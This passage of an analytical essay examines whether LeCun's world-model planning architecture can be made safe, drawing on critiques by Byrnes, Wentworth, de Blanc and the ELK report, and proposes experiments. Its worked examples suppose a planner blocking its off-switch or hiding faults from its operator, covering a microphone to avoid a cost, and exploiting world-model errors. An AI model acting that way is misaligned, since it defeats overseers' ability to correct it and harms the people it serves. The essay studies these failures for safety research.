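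*圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reports an interview in which LeCun called language models inherently unsafe. He argued that current training methods only make dangerous outputs less likely, and that an input unlike the training data can still trigger one. His planner would simulate candidate plans, discard any that break a safety constraint, and choose the remaining plan that comes closest to the goal, so its design would make it unable to break the constraints.

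With an explicit cost, an overseer can read how much the guardrail adds to each plan's cost, change the guardrail's weight, and immediately see which plan has the lowest total. To do the same with a chatbot's caution, the overseer would first have to find it among the neural network's weights.

How much protection guardrails give depends on how the planner combines their costs with the task cost. The 2022 paper adds them. If a safe plan has a task cost of 10, and a plan that breaks a guardrail has a task cost of 2, the planner chooses the safe one only if the penalty for breaking the guardrail is above 8. Discarding every plan that breaks a constraint, as in the interview, removes this trade-off, but the machine then needs something safe to do when every plan breaks one.

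Under both rules, the guardrail checks predicted states. If the world model wrongly predicts that the arm will miss a person, the plan passes. DINO-WM's adversarial plans show that a search can find plans that depend on such mistakes. The guarantee "by construction" therefore holds for what actually happens only if the predictions are right.

The configurator is another weak point because it sets the weights of the intrinsic terms. The terms themselves are fixed, but a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the machine's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. He would let the configurator make only simple weight changes to the intrinsic cost and more flexible changes to the critic. But setting a weight to zero is a simple change, so designers would also have to prevent the configurator from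 changing the guardrails' weights.

### What AMI Labs has and has not built

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which he founded to develop this approach. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and its first partner is the health AI company Nabla. AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", for uses such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare. The Korea Times's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (October 2026) described the company's world models as still in development.

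The working planners in the Brown slides include DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and the robot version of V-JEPA 2. Their encoder, predictor and search correspond to perception, the world model and the actor in LeCun's proposal. Their cost is the distance to a goal embedding, and they have no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports LeCun saying that V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in video. Flagging such events is evidence about what the models have learned to predict, but it doesn't test a guardrail.

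In the slides, LeCun calls the complete architecture a "long-term vision" and uses a trip from an office in New York to Paris as an example of planning at several levels. The top level's objective is to reduce the distance to Paris, so it sets the airport as a subgoal, and a lower level finds a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails. In the 2022 paper, LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design and doesn't specify how it would divide a task into subgoals.

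Nakamura and colleagues' safety filter is probably the closest working example of a guardrail in a latent space. It is separate from the task policy, whereas LeCun wants the constraint to be part of the planner's objective.

### Costs for things no sensor measures

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed criticism in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind machines, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem in the intrinsic cost.

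Programmers write the intrinsic cost before the world model has learned anything. They can connect one term to a battery gauge and another to a force sensor, whose readings mean the same thing before and after training. The world model can learn to predict those readings because the true values arrive a moment later. Byrnes points out that no sensor measures honesty. If the machine represents honesty at all, it does so in some learned pattern that the programmers can't identify in advance. Joy is just as hard to write a term for. A fixed formula could detect smiles, but a planner could satisfy it by showing the camera photographs of smiling people.

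Even a simple guardrail can fail if it reads the learned state directly. Take the three plans from the first section, which end at A = (2, 0), B = (1, 3) and C = (0, 1), where x is progress with the parcel and y is the room left to people. The planner scores each plan by x, and a fixed guardrail subtracts 5 if the second coordinate is below 1. The scores are −3, 1 and 0, so the planner picks B. Now suppose that further training swaps the two coordinates:

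| Plan | New embedding | Progress | Guardrail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The planner now picks A, which leaves people no room, and the guardrail penalises C, which leaves some. Training could adapt an ordinary reward head to the new coordinates, but it isn't allowed to change this cost. Fixing the cost is meant to keep the machine's drives from drifting, but it lets their meaning change whenever perception keeps learning.

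Engineers could get around this by training a classifier on labelled examples, like the one the safety filter uses for spilled sweets, and retraining it whenever the encoder changes. The guardrail would then no longer be a fixed formula, and its reliability would depend on the labels. People can label a spill from a picture, but to label an answer as dishonest they have to know what the machine represented as true when it gave that answer.

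*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture. Byrnes worries, among other things, that an AI may see a plan as a brilliant solution when people would reject it. The reply counters that people already disagree about plans in this way. It recommends that AI systems reason from explicit scientific theories and that people and machines keep working through their disagreements. Explicit theories would give overseers something to check, but programmers would still need a way to write a cost for honesty.

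### When the critic and the intrinsic cost disagree

Byrnes's second objection is that the critic may come to differ from the intrinsic cost it learned to predict. In a small example, the critic of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent assigned high value to the wall at the end of the level rather than to the coin that earned the reward.

In LeCun's design, the critic's predicted cost can differ from the actual cost because the critic learns from what the machine did next. Suppose a robot has often stood beside a hot stove but always backed away, so its memory contains no burns. The critic will predict a low cost for standing there. If a new task requires the robot to reach across the stove, a plan that ends beside it will look safe. The robot could correct the critic by getting burned, but LeCun uses a world model mainly to avoid learning from such harmful experience.

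The machine could also be unsafe when the two costs agree closely. Suppose the intrinsic cost rises when a microphone picks up a cry of pain. A perfectly accurate critic would predict a low cost after the robot covers the microphone, so the planner could choose to cover it. A critic that had learned to respond to injuries instead would predict the intrinsic cost less accurately in this case, but would lead the robot to act better. An overseer therefore has to compare both costs with what people want.

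An incomplete cost function can also give a machine a reason to resist correction. Suppose finishing a task has a cost of 1, being switched off early has a cost of 10, and blocking the switch adds 0.1. If p is the chance that someone presses the switch, leaving it alone has an expected cost of 1 + 9p, while blocking it has a cost of 1.1. The planner therefore blocks the switch whenever p is above about 1.1%. LeCun argues that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate, but this planner would block the switch without such a drive. A guardrail against blocking the switch would rule out this plan, but the machine might also avoid being switched off by hiding a fault from its operator, and preventing that would require another term in the cost function.

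### Whose variables the cost refers to

Honesty is one case of a wider difficulty. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world. A parent wants a child to be safe at school, where the parent can't see the child. A machine that minimised the parent's worry could do so by sending reassuring messages. To do what the parent wants, the machine needs a cost that refers to the child's safety, but its world model may have no variable that corresponds to the parent's idea of safety.

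Researchers have often found a usable match for physical quantities, such as the positions that probes recovered from many of the systems in earlier sections. The board-game network represented "mine or theirs" where a person might expect "black or white", but anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. Wentworth himself has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at similar concepts. If he is right, finding the variables people care about may be feasible, although nobody has shown this for a concept like honesty.

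Parts of LeCun's design could make the match harder to find. The configurator prompts the perception module to extract information relevant to the current task, but a guardrail often needs other information. AMI Labs also wants its models to ignore unpredictable details. A toddler's next step is hard to predict, but a robot carrying hot soup needs to allow for it. LeCun's world model can represent several possible futures, which would help only if the encoder has kept information about the toddler.

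Even a correct match may not last if the agent's model changes. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has a goal defined on the states of its model and then replaces that model with a better one. The old goal may have no definite meaning in the new model. De Blanc proposes translating it by looking for maps between the two sets of states that make the models' predictions agree as closely as possible.

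Suppose a robot's first model has one state for "person on the floor", with a cost of 5 for driving over it, and its second model distinguishes a sleeping person from a mannequin. Both lie still, so translating the cost to the second model by matching only movements will give them the same cost. The robot will take needless detours if that cost is 5, and may drive over someone if it is 0. It needs to know what the original cost was for, and neither model's predictions contain that information. LeCun's machine would face this problem whenever its world model learned a new distinction.

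The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar difficulty in getting information from a model's internal state. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People train a second network to answer, from the AI's internal state, whether the diamond is still there. That network might learn to report what the internal state implies about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people can label correctly, but differ if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A guardrail trained on people's labels could fail in the same way, by learning to predict what looks safe to them.

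### Guardrails as an engineering problem

LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails gradually. In a 2023 interview with the Korean newspaper 중앙일보, *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다*, he said that aircraft became safe through decades of trial and correction, and that AI needs the same process. In the interview reported by 鉅亨網, he conceded that the cost function could be badly designed and the world model's predictions could be inaccurate, but argued that engineers can debug and verify such failures, unlike a language model's errors.

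The evidence from DINO-WM partly supports LeCun. Tian and colleagues traced its adversarial plans on the Wall task to faulty position labels, and correcting the labels removed most of these plans. The separation between encoder, predictor and cost helped them find the cause, but they also needed the simulator to show where the agent had really gone. Engineers know to investigate a plane crash because the failure is obvious, but they may see nothing to investigate in a machine that has learned to look honest.

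In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun calls recent incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face "totally preventable" and blames badly designed sandboxes. He says the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. If so, the incident also illustrates Byrnes's concern, because a planner that minimises an incomplete cost is likewise following its instructions exactly.

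### Disputes that an experiment could settle

Researchers could already test whether guardrails hold up under a more extensive search. They could add a guardrail cost to LeWorldModel in a simulator, for example one for coming too close to a moving figure, and run the planner with 30, 300 and 3,000 candidates per round. They would then measure the share of plans that break the guardrail even though the model predicted they would respect it. If this share rises with the size of the search, and better data and checks fail to bring it down, that would cast serious doubt on LeCun's claim of safety by construction. If engineers can keep it low, one of the main objections to that claim becomes much weaker for systems of this kind.

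Researchers could measure the effect of continued learning just as easily by freezing a guardrail, continuing to train the encoder, and counting the guardrail's mistakes on the same labelled scenes at regular intervals. They could test the critic by comparing its predictions with the intrinsic cost that follows, separately for familiar states and for states that only the planner's search would reach.

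A test for honesty needs a setting where the experimenters know more than the people who supply the labels. The experimenters could build a simulated vault with a camera that can be fooled, train the reporting network only on cases that a viewer would judge correctly, and then fool the camera to see which answer the network gives in that setting. This would not satisfy the Alignment Research Center, which wants a method that works even in the worst case, because no number of successful trials can establish that.

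LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about whether engineers will get the chance to correct a serious mistake. That depends on how quickly such machines become capable and whether their early failures are visible and small enough to recover from. LeCun expects engineers to have time. In June 2026 he said of human-level systems, "It's not going to happen next year," according to Observer.
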